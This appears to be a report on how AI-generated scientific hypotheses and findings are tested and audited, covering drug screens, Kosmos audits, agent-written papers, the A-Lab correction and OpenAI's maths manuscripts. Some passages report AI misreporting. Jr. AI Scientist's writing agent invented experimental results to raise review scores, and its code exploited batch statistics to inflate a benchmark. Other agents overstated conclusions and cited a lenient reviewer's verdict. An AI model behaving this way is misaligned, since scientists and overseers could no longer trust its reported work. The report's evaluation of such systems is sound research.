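Questions with unpublished answers are a good test of a hypothesis generator, because the answers can't be in its training data and the laboratory work is already complete. But one question can't establish a success rate, particularly when only matches make news. In a fair test, researchers would collect perhaps 50 unpublished results from different laboratories, ask the system about all of them and publish every outcome. Specialists from outside those laboratories would answer the same questions using the same papers. This would show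 how often the system finds the right explanation and how much of its success comes from the papers people choose to give it.

### Robin and macular degeneration

FutureHouse, a non-profit research organisation, built Robin to cover more of the research cycle. Nature reports that Robin uses OpenAI's o4-mini and Anthropic's Claude 3.7. The researchers applied it to dry age-related macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness with few treatments. A layer of cells behind the eye's light-sensing cells swallows and digests their worn-out parts. Robin proposed treating the disease by helping this layer do so better, and suggested drugs that might work. People carried out the experiments on cells, and Robin analysed the results and proposed further tests.

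In the first version of the study, a preprint from May 2025, the leading candidate was ripasudil, a glaucoma drug used in Japan. The FutureHouse team stated that nobody had proposed it for dry macular degeneration. However, ripasudil is a ROCK inhibitor, and other researchers had already connected that class of drugs with macular degeneration. In 2015, Souska Zandi and colleagues found that blocking one form of ROCK reduced the growth of abnormal blood vessels in the eyes of mice. Such vessels are typical of the wet form, and Zandi's group studied immune cells rather than the layer that Robin targeted. Their findings therefore weaken a claim to have found a new class of drugs for macular degeneration, but not the narrower claim about ripasudil and the dry form.

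When the study appeared in *Nature*, attention moved to a second drug, KL001, an experimental compound that nobody has given to people. In *Robin*, Ghareeb (2026) describes how the system proposed using KL001 to change the cells' daily rhythm, a mechanism that, to the team's knowledge, nobody had proposed before. Researchers have known since the 1970s that the disposal of worn-out parts follows a daily cycle, so the new idea is to use that cycle to treat the disease. The team confirmed Robin's results in retinal cells grown from human stem cells.

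Human analysts reached the same conclusions as Robin from the same raw data. This partly addresses the problem of a system interpreting tests of its own ideas. Such a check can reveal a mistake in Robin's analysis, but a flaw in the experiment would mislead both Robin and the analysts. Ghareeb does not mention how many of Robin's other suggestions failed, so we can't calculate a success rate from the two successful drugs.

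### Drug pairs against breast cancer cells

Abdel-Rehim and colleagues tested all twelve drug pairs that GPT-4 first proposed for breast cancer, and they reported the failures as well as the successes. They scored each pair by how much better it worked than the more effective of its two drugs alone, averaged over a range of doses.

Five of the twelve pairs had positive scores. Three of them scored higher than the better of the two established cancer treatments used as positive controls (1.02): itraconazole with atenolol (4.83), simvastatin with disulfiram (3.29), and dipyridamole with mebendazole (2.49). The researchers found none of the twelve combinations in the cancer literature, although other groups had already tested several of the individual drugs on the same cells.

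These effects are small. A score of 4.83 means the pair suppressed the cells by about five percentage points more than the better single drug. Under the software's usual guideline, scores between −10 and 10 are additive, and only higher scores count as "synergy". Only simvastatin with disulfiram scored above 10, in a later test and within its best range of doses.

A pair could beat the positive control without being the better cancer treatment, because the score measures what the second drug adds, and doxorubicin, one of the drugs in the control pair, was already very effective alone. At all but the highest dose, the individual drugs that GPT-4 chose harmed non-cancerous breast cells slightly more often than cancer cells, with eight of the 18 reducing the survival of the non-cancerous cells and six reducing that of the cancer cells. The combinations did better, and eight of the twelve pairs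 scored higher on the cancer cells than on the non-cancerous ones.

The group then gave GPT-4 a summary of these results and asked for more ideas. Three of its four new pairs had positive scores, compared with five of twelve in the first round. This is weak evidence of improvement, because if the two rounds were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least this large in the same direction about 28% of the time. The new pairs were also safer guesses, because GPT-4 had built them from drugs in the first screen, several of which had proved toxic to the cancer cells.

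At the same time, the researchers retested three of the first-round pairs, and all three scored above zero again. They did not retest the pair with the highest first score, itraconazole with atenolol, although a top score most needs a second measurement.

A control group of random drug pairs would have made the study much more informative. Twelve of GPT-4's 18 drugs were toxic to the cancer cells at some dose, so pairing those drugs at random might also have produced several combinations with positive scores.

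### Yeast experiments with fewer people involved

King's group at Chalmers has since given an AI system much more of the work. *AI scientist autonomously generates and validates new biological discoveries* (Wik, 2026) describes a laboratory in which the system studies brewer's yeast. Its developers gave it information on the yeast's genome and metabolism, along with earlier research. The system looks for promising questions, recommends experiments, evaluates the outcomes and revises its ideas.

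The system generated 1,933 hypotheses and directed robots to test some of them. One of its findings was that the amino acid glutamate makes yeast grow even more slowly when the cells also have to cope with spermine, a compound that cells produce naturally. Although the title of Wik's paper includes the word "autonomously", people set the limits on what the system could do and did some of the handling.

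People decided in advance which organism, chemicals and measurements the system could use, and the robots could test any hypothesis within those limits without approval from a panel of experts. This is a reasonable trade-off in yeast research, where a bad idea wastes a few cultures and no patient depends on the result. King told Wik that people remain essential for setting research priorities, interpreting the wider significance of results and ethical oversight, but he did not list judging each hypothesis before it is tested.

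### From a cell result to a treatment

None of the medical studies has produced a treatment. According to Nature's press release, the drugs from both Co-Scientist and Robin still need preclinical tests and clinical trials, and most drugs that enter trials fail.

The drugs in the liver experiment still need much more testing. The team added them at the same time as the protein that causes scarring, so the experiment measured whether the drugs prevent fibrosis. Most patients already have scars when they see a doctor, and would need a drug that stops or reverses the damage. Guan and colleagues note that many drugs with promising preclinical results failed in trials because they were unsafe or didn't work.

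An approved drug has an advantage because doctors know how people react to it. Vorinostat did not cause obvious liver injury in earlier patients. But those patients had cancer. Side effects such as fatigue and a low platelet count may be acceptable for them but not for someone with mild fibrosis who would take the drug for years. A drug may also have been withdrawn since its approval. Bayer took cerivastatin, one of the three active leukaemia drugs, off the market in 2001 after patients died from severe muscle damage.

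Another obstacle is that some of the drugs were clearly toxic to cancer cells only at 25 micromolar, the highest concentration Abdel-Rehim and colleagues tested, which they call quite high. A person may not tolerate enough of a drug to reach that concentration in a tumour. The cells also came from a single cell line that laboratories have used for more than 40 years, while breast cancer is a group of different diseases.

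### Nobody tested the rejected ideas

These experiments show that tests in cells support some AI hypotheses. They provide almost no evidence about whether people are good at choosing among them, because no study tested the ones that people rejected.

In the leukaemia study, the laboratory tested only candidates that had passed both the scoring and the expert review. Three of the five worked, but this doesn't show whether the selection helped. If 60% of the rejected drugs would also have worked, the selection only shortened the list, whereas if only 5% would have worked, it was excellent. The study also can't show how many effective drugs the clinician rejected, because the rejected drugs weren't tested.

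By contrast, the researchers in the breast cancer and liver studies tested every pair or target on the AI system's list, so there was no vetting to evaluate. If a few pharmacologists had spent a few hours reading about GPT-4's twelve pairs and sorting them into likely and unlikely before the screen, the results would have given a first, rough measure of how well vetting works on real drug hypotheses.

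Medical statisticians know this problem as verification bias. If doctors do biopsies only on patients with a positive scan, they learn how many positive scans were wrong but not how many tumours the scan missed. The remedy is to do the biopsy on some of the others too. For AI hypotheses, such a study could work like this:

1. The AI system produces its list, including the ideas that its own ranking would normally discard.
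2. Experts record a verdict on every idea before anyone tests it.
3. The laboratory tests the ideas that passed and a random sample of those that failed, under code numbers so that the staff don't know which is which.
4. The analysts scale up the results from the sample. If the laboratory tested one rejected idea in ten, each good one that it finds stands for about ten.

The results would give the shares of good and bad ideas that pass vetting, which are the two inputs to the yield formula. The laboratory should sample the ideas rejected by the AI system's ranking separately from those rejected by the experts. Otherwise it couldn't tell whether the system or an expert was responsible for a lost discovery.

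The sample of rejected proposals has to be fairly large when good ideas are rare. In the earlier example of 1,000 proposals, reviewers rejected 865, including ten good ones. If the laboratory tests 100 of the 865, it will find about one good idea on average, and there is a 29% chance that it will find none. Even if it finds none, the 865 could plausibly include up to about 24 good ideas. If the test wrongly passes 5% of bad ideas, it will also produce about five false successes in the sample, so the laboratory would have to repeat every positive test before counting the proposal as wrongly rejected.

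Researchers may be able to avoid some of this cost by using existing screens. Steven Corsello and colleagues reported in 2020 that they had tested 4,518 drugs on 578 human cancer cell lines, most of them without any prior reason to expect an effect. A team could ask an AI system and a panel of experts to choose from the same drugs, then look up how the rejected ones had performed. However, the results are public, so a language model may have learned from them. A newer screen with unreleased results would avoid that problem.

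An automated laboratory like the one at Chalmers could also do this with new experiments. It already has robots and a list of 1,933 hypotheses, so it could queue a random selection of the untested ones. Biologists could judge these hypotheses while the cultures grow.

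## Audits of AI findings after they were reported

An audit checks whether the evidence supports a reported finding, often by re-examining the same data. Audits matter most when an AI system both proposes an idea and analyses the data, because readers of its report see what looks like a result rather than a suggestion.

Kosmos, made by Edison Scientific, is such a system. A scientist gives it a dataset and a research goal, and for up to 12 hours its agents read papers, write code to analyse the data and revise their hypotheses. Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025) report in *Kosmos* that an average run executes 42,000 lines of code and reads 1,500 papers. Every statement in the system's report links to the code or paper behind it, but few readers would have time to follow all the links.

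### Comparing Kosmos's genes with random ones

Nusrat and Nusrat (2025), in *When AI Does Science*, audited claims that Kosmos had made from three public datasets on radiation and cancer. They rebuilt each analysis and compared the result with a null model. For the null model, they replaced the genes Kosmos had chosen with random ones, thousands of times, and counted how often the random genes did as well.

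One claim was about DNA repair. When radiation damages a cell's DNA, a protein called p53 switches on genes that help the cell respond. Kosmos proposed that the activity of five DNA-repair genes before the radiation would predict the strength of this response. The audit worked like this:

1. For each of four human cell lines, average the activity of the five genes before irradiation.
2. Average the increase in activity of nine genes that p53 controls, six hours after irradiation.
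3. Calculate the rank correlation between the two averages. It is 1 if they put the cell lines in the same order and −1 if they put them in opposite orders. The result was −0.40.
4. Replace the five genes with five random ones and calculate the correlation again. Do this 10,000 times.
5. Count the random sets with a correlation of at least 0.40 in either direction.

The count came to 75.6% of the random sets, so the DNA-repair genes predicted the response no better than chance.

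The data could neither support this hypothesis nor rule it out, so Kosmos should not have presented it as a discovery, and Nusrat and Nusrat go too far in calling it refuted. Four cell lines can be ranked in only 24 ways, and 18 of those (75%) give a correlation of at least 0.40 in either direction. Even a perfect correlation would occur by chance 8.3% of the time (two of the 24 rankings), so no set of genes could have reached the usual 5% threshold.

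The table shows all the results of the audit.

| Claim | Data | Result | Random genes that did as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five DNA-repair genes predict the p53 response | 4 cell lines | Correlation of −0.40 | 75.6% |
| The gene OGT predicts how far one group of genes falls in activity after radiation | 16 breast cancer cell lines | Correlation of 0.23 | 34.1% |
| The gene CDO1 predicts how far another group rises | The same 16 cell lines | Correlation of 0.70 | 0.39% |
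| A 12-gene signature predicts which prostate cancers return after treatment | 248 patients | 61.3% of pairs ranked correctly | 1.66% |
| The same signature, judged by the difference in risk | The same 248 patients | Hazard ratio of 2.46 | 37.4% |

The 12-gene signature's results on two measures seem to conflict. The first measure is how often, in a pair of patients, the cancer returned sooner in the one with the higher score. The signature ranked 61.3% of pairs correctly, compared with 50% for guessing, and few random signatures did as well. The second is the hazard ratio, which is how much the rate of recurrence rises when the score increases by one unit. Many random signatures had a hazard ratio at least as large.

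The units may explain part of the conflict. If patients' scores on a signature hardly vary, one unit is a very large difference between patients, so the ratio per unit can be large. Unless the analysts put all the signatures on the same scale, the ranking of pairs is the fairer comparison. Nusrat and Nusrat classify the signature as ambiguous.

An ordinary significance test would have made the 12-gene signature look more convincing, with a p-value of 0.007. But that test only checks whether the signature has any connection with recurrence, and in cancer many genes do, often because they are more active in fast-growing tumours. David Venet and colleagues showed in 2011 that most random gene signatures are significantly associated with breast cancer outcome. Comparison with random signatures is therefore a stricter test, and a more useful one when the claim is that these 12 genes in particular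 are special.

### Why CDO1 still needs new data

CDO1 was the audit's clear success, but the audit used the same 16 cell lines that Kosmos had already analysed. If Kosmos chose the gene because it stood out in those cell lines, it was bound to stand out again in the audit.

The null model compared CDO1 with genes picked at random, which would be fair if Kosmos had named the gene before looking at the data. But about 39 of the 10,000 random genes did as well as CDO1, so a system that searched all 10,000 could have reported any of those 39 with an equally strong correlation.

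A null model for such a search would have to repeat the search. The analysts could shuffle the responses among the cell lines, search all the genes for the strongest correlation, and do this thousands of times. CDO1's correlation would then have to be stronger than the strongest one found in most of the shuffles. Kosmos also used published research on metabolism and stress when it chose CDO1, so it may not have relied on the correlation alone.

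The audit is better at exposing weak claims than at confirming strong ones. Nusrat and Nusrat acknowledge that their method can confirm an association but not a cause, and that independent datasets or experiments would be a better test. They also point out that genes in the same pathway tend to act together, so real gene sets differ from random ones in ways their null model ignores.

### What the developers' own check measured

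Kosmos's developers had already checked its accuracy in a different way. They took 102 statements from three reports they considered representative and asked expert scientists to reproduce each one with their own analysis or literature search, without seeing the code or papers Kosmos had cited. Mitchener and colleagues report the results as percentages, and the counts in this table are the only ones that fit them.

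| Type of statement | Accurate | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | 47 of 55 | 85.5% |
| Literature | 23 of 28 | 82.1% |
| Interpretation | 11 of 19 | 57.9% |
| All | 81 of 102 | 79.4% |

Interpretations combine the data with the literature, and they are usually what a scientist would want to act on. With only 19 of them, the true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 34% to 80%. Mitchener and colleagues suggest that Kosmos does worse on interpretations because it tends to confuse statistically significant results with scientifically valuable ones. The evaluators also noted that its claims were often too strong.

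An average discovery in a Kosmos report contains about 25 claims. If 79.4% of claims are accurate, about five are wrong, and the reader doesn't know which ones. Mitchener and colleagues write that no automated method can reliably judge whether a claim is accurate, novel and significant, so experts have to spend a lot of time on each report.

This check and the audit by Nusrat and Nusrat measure different things. A reported correlation of −0.40 between five genes and the p53 response counts as accurate if an expert repeats the calculation and gets −0.40, even though the null model shows that the correlation is not evidence of a real relationship. A high score for data analysis therefore shows that the code mostly works, but not that the findings are real.

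The developers' own case studies include good calculations followed by doubtful interpretations. In a study of scarring in the heart, Kosmos and human analysts each identified 32 proteins as possible causes, and 31 were the same. Kosmos then proposed that a DNA variant near the gene for one of these proteins disrupts a site where a small RNA molecule binds, but the researchers did not find that site in databases of predicted binding sites. In a study of cooled mouse brains, Kosmos matched the original team's measurements almost exactly but ruled out a competing explanation that the data could not test, because they came from a single point in time.

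### A pattern with a simpler explanation

Null models can only identify patterns that chance could produce, so finding a wrong explanation for a real pattern usually takes someone who knows the subject.

The University of Melbourne's *When AI co-scientists accelerate the pace of science* describes a pilot in which three medical research teams gave public data to an AI system that could work on a problem for up to 12 hours. Lisa Hui's team used its own published data on proteins from tiny packages that fetal tissues release into amniotic fluid, the liquid around a fetus. The system's main finding was that cells seemed to sort proteins into these packages differently as pregnancy progressed.

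On closer inspection, the team found that the claim relied on few samples and had little statistical support. The specialists also suggested a simpler explanation, that different tissues contribute to the fluid at different stages of pregnancy, so the mix of proteins would change even if no cell changed how it sorted them. They did not test this either, but it requires no new mechanism. Hui still found the exercise useful because the system had suggested new questions and proteins that her team had not prioritised.

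A second team, of cancer genetics specialists, received a sensible ranking of genes, but many of the references led to unrelated papers, and the system sometimes misapplied the rules for judging whether a mutation matters to a patient. A third team, studying childhood disadvantage, sometimes found the amount of output overwhelming. All three teams saw false citations, overconfident conclusions and unsupported hypotheses. The university said the most dangerous outputs were those that were almost right, because only an expert would think to question them.

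Hui's team audited claims about data it had worked on for years, an advantage that many users would not have. A laboratory using AI to enter an unfamiliar field would be less likely to notice the simpler explanation.

### Two papers judged by people who knew the question

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) built a method on this kind of expertise. They gave an agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The papers were not yet public, so the agent couldn't look up their findings. It worked on each question for six days, with $3,000 for calls to the model and separate funds for computing. Researchers who had written the papers then reviewed the results.

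The authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments, but their conclusions did not follow from the experiments. One agent tried a few ways of using a model's internal signals to detect unfamiliar data. None worked, so it concluded that no such signal would help. Viet Nguyen, who had worked on the same question, called that conclusion a huge leap.

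The agents' early hypotheses resembled the authors' own first ideas, but the agents tested them on small or artificial datasets, gave up on them quickly and settled for weaker claims. An inadequate test can lead researchers to discard a good idea as easily as poor vetting can, and they may then be less likely to try it again because they think an experiment has refuted it. Both agents could have run better tests, since each finished with more than half of its budget for model calls unspent.

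AI reviewers had already found many of the faults that the human experts later raised. One pointed out that the failure of six hand-designed statistics does not prove that nothing would work. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats instead of running better experiments. The reviewers also listed serious faults alongside many minor ones, and the agents treated them all as equally important. One outside review tool was more lenient than the rest, and both agents cited its favourable verdict in their final reports.

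The agents' own review program never recommended accepting either paper. This doesn't show that the program is a reliable check, because a program that rejected every paper would have done the same.

There were only two papers, and the human reviewers knew that an AI system had written them. The reviewers may also have preferred the approach they had taken themselves. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the two projects with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and found nearly all the same failures, so a fault in one particular model is a less likely explanation.

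### Borrowed ideas that looked new

Experiments can't show whether a method is new, because a copied method performs as well as the original. Checking novelty requires searching earlier work.

For *All That Glitters is Not Novel* (2025), Gupta and Pruthi asked 13 experts in language processing to look for unacknowledged borrowing in 50 research documents written by AI. Gupta and Pruthi generated 36 of the documents with the program from the Stanford study of research ideas. The other 14 were examples that developers had already published, four from the Stanford study and ten from a system called The AI Scientist.

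The experts scored each document from 1 (completely original) to 5 (a direct copy). A 5 meant that every part of the method matched one or two earlier papers, and a 4 meant that a large part of the method combined two or three earlier papers without credit. When an expert gave a 4 or 5, Gupta and Pruthi wrote to the earlier papers' authors and adjusted the score based on their replies.

They confirmed 12 of the 50 cases (24%), seven of them direct copies. Another six had high scores, but the researchers could not reach the earlier papers' authors. If all six were also confirmed, the share would be 36%. The confirmed cases included five of the 14 published examples, among them two of the four from the Stanford study, where reviewers had rated AI ideas as more novel than human ones.

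The difference in instructions helps explain how both results can be true. The Stanford reviewers scored novelty along with several other qualities, while Gupta and Pruthi's experts had to assume that a document was copied and search for the source. That assumption made them more likely to find borrowing, but also to see it where there was only a resemblance. Asking the earlier authors is a useful safeguard, although they may be inclined to recognise their own work. The study also lacks a comparison with human proposals, some of which would probably score 4 or 5 too.

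The program that generated the proposals also checked them for copying. It searched a database of papers, and a language model compared each proposal with the ten closest matches. This check removed only about 1% of the proposals, and every document that the experts scored as a direct copy had passed a check of this kind. Gupta and Pruthi also had a language model disguise the ideas of 480 existing papers, and the automatic detectors they tried were inadequate even on these deliberate copies.

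People can also mistakenly announce an old result as new. In October 2025, an OpenAI manager wrote that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems from the mathematician Paul Erdős's collection. According to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*, the model had found existing solutions in the literature. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists the problems, corrected the claim right away, explaining that "open" on his site means only that he doesn't know of a solution.

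### The A-Lab's new materials

The best-known dispute over novelty concerns the A-Lab, an automated laboratory in Berkeley, California, that tries to make compounds that computer calculations predict to be stable. Robots prepare the samples, and software identifies the products by how they scatter X-rays. *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, *Nature*, 2023) reported 41 new compounds from 58 attempts over 17 days.

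In 2024, Josh Leeman and colleagues re-examined the X-ray data and concluded that none of the compounds was new. They found that about two-thirds were probably known, disordered versions of the predicted compounds, and that most of the rest had already appeared in the literature. *Experimental Evaluation of High-Throughput Structure Predictions* (Di Gianluca, Grossmann and colleagues, 2026) summarises the dispute.

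The calculations predict ordered crystals, in which each element has its own positions. In a real sample, two elements may share the same positions at random. Ordered and disordered versions can produce similar X-ray patterns, so the analyst has to fit both models to the data to tell them apart. An analyst who checks only for the predicted crystal can mistake a known disordered compound for it.

The A-Lab team had compared its targets with a second database, from Google DeepMind. But if both databases assume that the elements stay in their own positions, their agreement is not evidence that the elements will do so.

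Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues answered in *Author Correction*, which *Nature* published in 2026. They write that they had meant the materials were new to the prediction platform, "not necessarily new to science". They removed one compound that the platform's training data had included by mistake, which left 40 successes. After reanalysing the X-ray patterns by hand, they confirmed 36 of the 40 successes and judged the other four inconclusive. Reviewers assessed the new analysis. The article's title now refers to "inorganic materials" instead of "novel materials".

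The correction settles the dispute about novelty largely in the critics' favour. Whether the 36 compounds count as successes depends on how partly disordered versions of a target are classified. Di Gianluca and colleagues point out that the A-Lab team counts them, while Leeman and colleagues consider a disordered compound a different material from the one predicted. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026) concludes that the record supports the claim that the laboratory can run such a campaign automatically, but that claims about its products should follow the corrected version.

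The error got past the software, the developers and *Nature*'s reviewers. Critics could find it because they had the X-ray data and knew what disorder looks like. Even so, the correction came more than two years after the first publication.

Di Gianluca and colleagues also tried to make 34 compounds from large databases of predicted materials. Only three were new compounds with an ordered structure that the databases predicted to be stable. Ten formed disordered versions. The researchers had tried to exclude known compounds, but a more thorough literature search afterwards showed that other groups had already reported three of the compounds they made. One of these was in a standard database of crystal structures but was still labelled as theoretical in another database.

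### What a proof checker can audit

In mathematics, a computer can do much of the checking. Someone first translates a theorem and its proof into a formal language such as Lean, and a program then checks that every step follows from the ones before it.

*Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*, by the software company noze, explains that people still need to check some things after Lean accepts a proof. The proof may rely on added axioms, which are assumptions nobody has proved, or contain "sorry", a placeholder that makes Lean accept a step without proof. People can search for both, but it is harder to notice when the formal theorem differs slightly from the one in the paper's title.

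In August 2026, OpenAI published ten results from its Astra model. According to OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, each one solved or made substantial progress on an old problem. Quartz reported that all ten had complete Lean proofs with no placeholders. But experts told Scientific American that the work used earlier ideas without proper citation (*OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say*). Lean could not have caught this because it only checks whether a proof is valid.

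On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published a much larger collection with less checking: 722 manuscripts in 372 groups of related results, all from an unreleased model. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, the company had given the model about 4,000 problems and warned that results without a Lean proof could contain errors.

Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results had a Lean proof. According to Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, a company representative told the website Retraction Watch that about half of the results had been published without full verification.

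OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error. The error invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two relied on. The company also revised 14 others. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* lists problems with proofs, statements, hypotheses and citations among the reasons. OpenAI said it found the errors in an internal audit.

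The three withdrawals out of 722 reflect what one company found in one day, in a collection where many of the proofs had not been through a proof checker, so they don't establish an error rate of 0.4%. One mistake can also spread when manuscripts build on each other, as the sign error did, so the number of manuscripts affected may be a poor measure of the number of separate mistakes.

Independent mathematicians have barely started on the rest, and some of it is hard to read. Melissa Lee wrote in The Conversation that a senior colleague had tried to read the manuscript on a problem that had long interested him. He found it so unclear that he would have rejected it immediately if a journal had sent it to him, according to Channel 24's *OpenAI опубликовала 722 математические работы, но ученые уже обнаружили в них ошибки* (2026). The proof may still be correct, but specialists can't vet a proof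 they can't follow, and without a Lean version nobody else can check it either.

OpenAI had consulted an independent group of mathematicians about how to publish the collection. The group has not endorsed the results, according to International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. Proof checkers also cannot test some claims, such as how the model found its answers. OpenAI told *Scientific American* that nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single agent, but it did not publish the prompts. In Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, the mathematician Andrew Sutherland advises treating such claims as unverified until others can use the model and repeat the results.

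### Which check caught which error

The table lists the main errors, the check that exposed each one and how long it took.

| Error | Check that caught it | How late |
|---|---|---|
| A result no better than chance (Kosmos, DNA repair) | Comparison with random genes | Within weeks of Kosmos's release |
| A doubtful explanation based on few samples (Melbourne) | Specialists who knew the data | When they examined the system's report |
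| Conclusions that the experiments did not support (Kirgis and colleagues) | Review by people who had studied the same question | After six days of work by the agents |
| Methods borrowed without credit (Gupta and Pruthi) | Experts told to search for earlier sources | Up to about six months after publication |
| Old solutions announced as new (Erdős problems) | The person who maintains the list of problems | Almost immediately |
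| Known materials reported as new (A-Lab) | Reanalysis of X-ray data and a literature search | Months for the critics, over two years for the correction |
| A sign error in a proof (OpenAI) | The company's internal audit | One day after publication |

These cases are not a random sample of AI findings. Auditors tend to choose claims that are famous, surprising or already in doubt, and journalists report the audits that find something wrong. The table also leaves out errors that nobody has caught yet, so its delays are probably shorter than they would be for all errors. To estimate how often a system is wrong, auditors would have to draw findings at random from everything it reported. Even the 102 statements from Kosmos came from three reports that its developers had selected.

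## How many ideas survive testing in machine learning, online products and drug development

Auditors choose which findings to examine, so their results don't show how often ideas fail. Some research groups and companies have instead counted every idea they tested, and a few have also counted the ideas they never tested.

### 4,879 ideas and 21 advances

Weng, Zhu and colleagues (2025) report the largest of these counts in *DeepScientist*. They gave an AI system three published methods and asked it to find better ones. One method detects AI-written text, another makes language models run faster, and the third identifies which agent is at fault when a group of AI agents fails at a task.

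In each cycle, the system reviewed its earlier ideas and results, identified a weakness in the current method and proposed ways to fix it. A language model gave every idea three scores from 0 to 100, for usefulness, quality and how much the system might learn by trying it. A coding agent then built and ran the idea with the highest total. Three experts supervised the work and checked the results, but the scores determined which ideas the system tested.

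| Task | Ideas proposed | Ideas tested | Advances | Advances as a share of tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting AI text | 2,472 | 600 | 7 | 1.2% |
| Finding the agent at fault | 1,077 | 196 | 12 | 6.1% |
| Speeding up language models | 1,330 | 312 | 2 | 0.6% |
| All | 4,879 | 1,108 | 21 | 1.9% |

An idea counted as an advance if it beat the existing method on a benchmark, which can be a low bar. The system's best method for speeding up language models raised output by only 1.9%, from 190.25 to 193.90 tokens (pieces of words) per second. The system made 312 attempts, so part of this small gain may be luck.

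The system also wrote five papers about its best methods. Three experienced researchers rated them 5.0 out of 10 on average, close to the 5.08 average for submissions to the ICLR conference that year. The reviewers praised the ideas but found that the experiments left out important comparisons.

Experts examined 300 of the failed attempts. About 60% had stopped early because of coding errors, and nearly all the others brought no improvement or made performance worse. If that sample is typical, coding errors prevented about 650 of the 1,087 failed ideas from being properly tested. That leaves roughly 456 tested ideas, including the 21 that succeeded, for a success rate of 4.6%. At the same rate, the other 650 would have produced about 30 more advances. The system uses its record of failures when it proposes new ideas, so a coding error may also lead it to avoid a good approach.

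To check whether the scoring helped, Weng and colleagues tested 100 randomly chosen ideas for each task and report a success rate of effectively zero. This is convincing evidence of a benefit only for the task of finding the agent at fault. At the success rates in the table, 100 tests would produce no advance only 0.2% of the time in that task, but 31% of the time in text detection and 53% of the time in speeding up models.

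Each idea cost about $5 to generate and $20 to test, plus about an hour on a graphics processor. The whole project cost about $100,000, or nearly $5,000 per advance. Weng and colleagues consider this approach practical only where tests are quick and cheap. For expensive work such as making new drugs, they recommend that people continue to lead on ideas.

### Ten ideas for each success

In *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report*, Miyai, Toyooka and colleagues (2025) aimed to find just one improvement on each of three published methods. For each method, they generated about ten ideas and found one that worked. People rejected some of the others after reading them, and experiments eliminated the rest, but the paper doesn't report how many were eliminated each way.

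Jr. AI Scientist's one success in ten can't be compared directly with DeepScientist's 21 in 4,879, because the two systems counted differently. Jr. AI Scientist could revise an idea up to 50 times and stopped as soon as a version beat the original method. If a useless revision has a 5% chance of beating the original by luck, there is a 92% chance that at least one of 50 will. Miyai and colleagues acknowledge that some of their successes may be due to chance and may not carry over to other data.

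Some of the apparent gains were also false. In one project, the task was to separate images of familiar kinds of object from images of unfamiliar kinds. The test program processed the images in batches that were either all familiar or all unfamiliar. The AI system wrote code that adjusted each image's score using statistics from the whole batch. Those statistics carried information about which kind of batch it was, so the results improved even though the method had not become better at judging single images.

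Miyai and colleagues write that an expert would recognise this mistake immediately. Human judgement was useful here even after the idea had passed its test, but the expert had to read the code, because the results alone looked like a success. The written reports could also mislead. When an AI reviewer asked for more experiments, the system's writing agent often invented their results, and the review score went up.

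### A sandbox with real people in it

Companies that run websites can test an idea with a randomised experiment, often called an A/B test, in which software assigns each visitor at random to the existing version or a new one. The company then compares the two groups on a measure such as the share of visitors who buy something. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average, so a difference too large to be chance is probably due to the change.

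An online test is a sandbox that exposes real customers to errors, unlike a laboratory, but it limits how many customers are affected and for how long. Showing a harmful change to 1% of users for two weeks does about 1/2,600 of the harm of showing it to everyone for a year, assuming the harm stops when the test does. That assumption holds for a confusing menu, but a fault that publishes people's addresses can keep harming them after the test ends.

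Testing on a smaller group limits the harm but makes the test weaker. If 5% of visitors normally buy something, a company needs about 120,000 visitors in each group to reliably detect a 5% relative change in sales, and about 3 million to detect a 1% change. A test on a few thousand people can detect disastrous errors but will miss most ordinary ones.

### How often staff ideas work

These tests also provide a human baseline, because companies have used them for years on ideas from their own staff. Ronny Kohavi, who led Microsoft's experimentation team, and his colleagues reported in 2009 that only about a third of the ideas they tested improved their intended measure. In 2017, Kohavi and Stefan Thomke added that another third made no clear difference and the remaining third made things worse. They wrote that only 10% to 20% of ideas succeeded at Google and at Bing, Microsoft's search engine.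 Established products tend to have lower success rates because their staff have already made the easier improvements.

Staff had thought all of these ideas worth building, so the figures are success rates for vetted ideas. They don't show how many ideas managers had turned down, or how many of those would have worked.

One of Bing's best ideas was a different way of displaying ad headlines, which an employee suggested in 2012. Managers gave it a low priority, and it waited more than six months until an engineer noticed that it would be easy to build and started a test. The change raised revenue by 12%, worth more than $100 million a year in the United States alone. The managers had hundreds of proposals to consider and could not tell how valuable this one was.

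Some ideas that pass a test will not help. If 10 of 100 ideas help, a test that passes 80% of those and 2.5% of the rest will let through about eight ideas that help and two that do not.

### An AI hypothesis on a live website

In *Accelerating Social Science Research via Agentic Hypothesization and Experimentation*, Sengupta, Marini and colleagues (2026) tried an AI hypothesis in such a test. Their system, ExperiGen, looks for patterns in large collections of text, images or web records. One agent proposes a hypothesis, and another measures the relevant features and runs statistical tests. The agents then refine the hypothesis over several rounds, using a stricter significance threshold to account for the repeated tries.

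In one example, the extra rounds led ExperiGen to reject a hypothesis that an earlier AI system had accepted. In a collection of speeches from the US Congress, the phrase "I ask unanimous consent" was more common among Republicans, and the earlier system accepted it as a sign of party. ExperiGen checked which party controlled Congress at the time, because the majority party uses the phrase to manage routine business. About 95% of the speeches came from sessions with a Republican majority, and the pattern reversed in a session with a Democratic majority.

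Its tests are not always this good. Sengupta and colleagues gave the testing agent 20 hypotheses from published studies. With their usual model, the agent handled 70% of the easy hypotheses correctly but only 50% of the hard ones.

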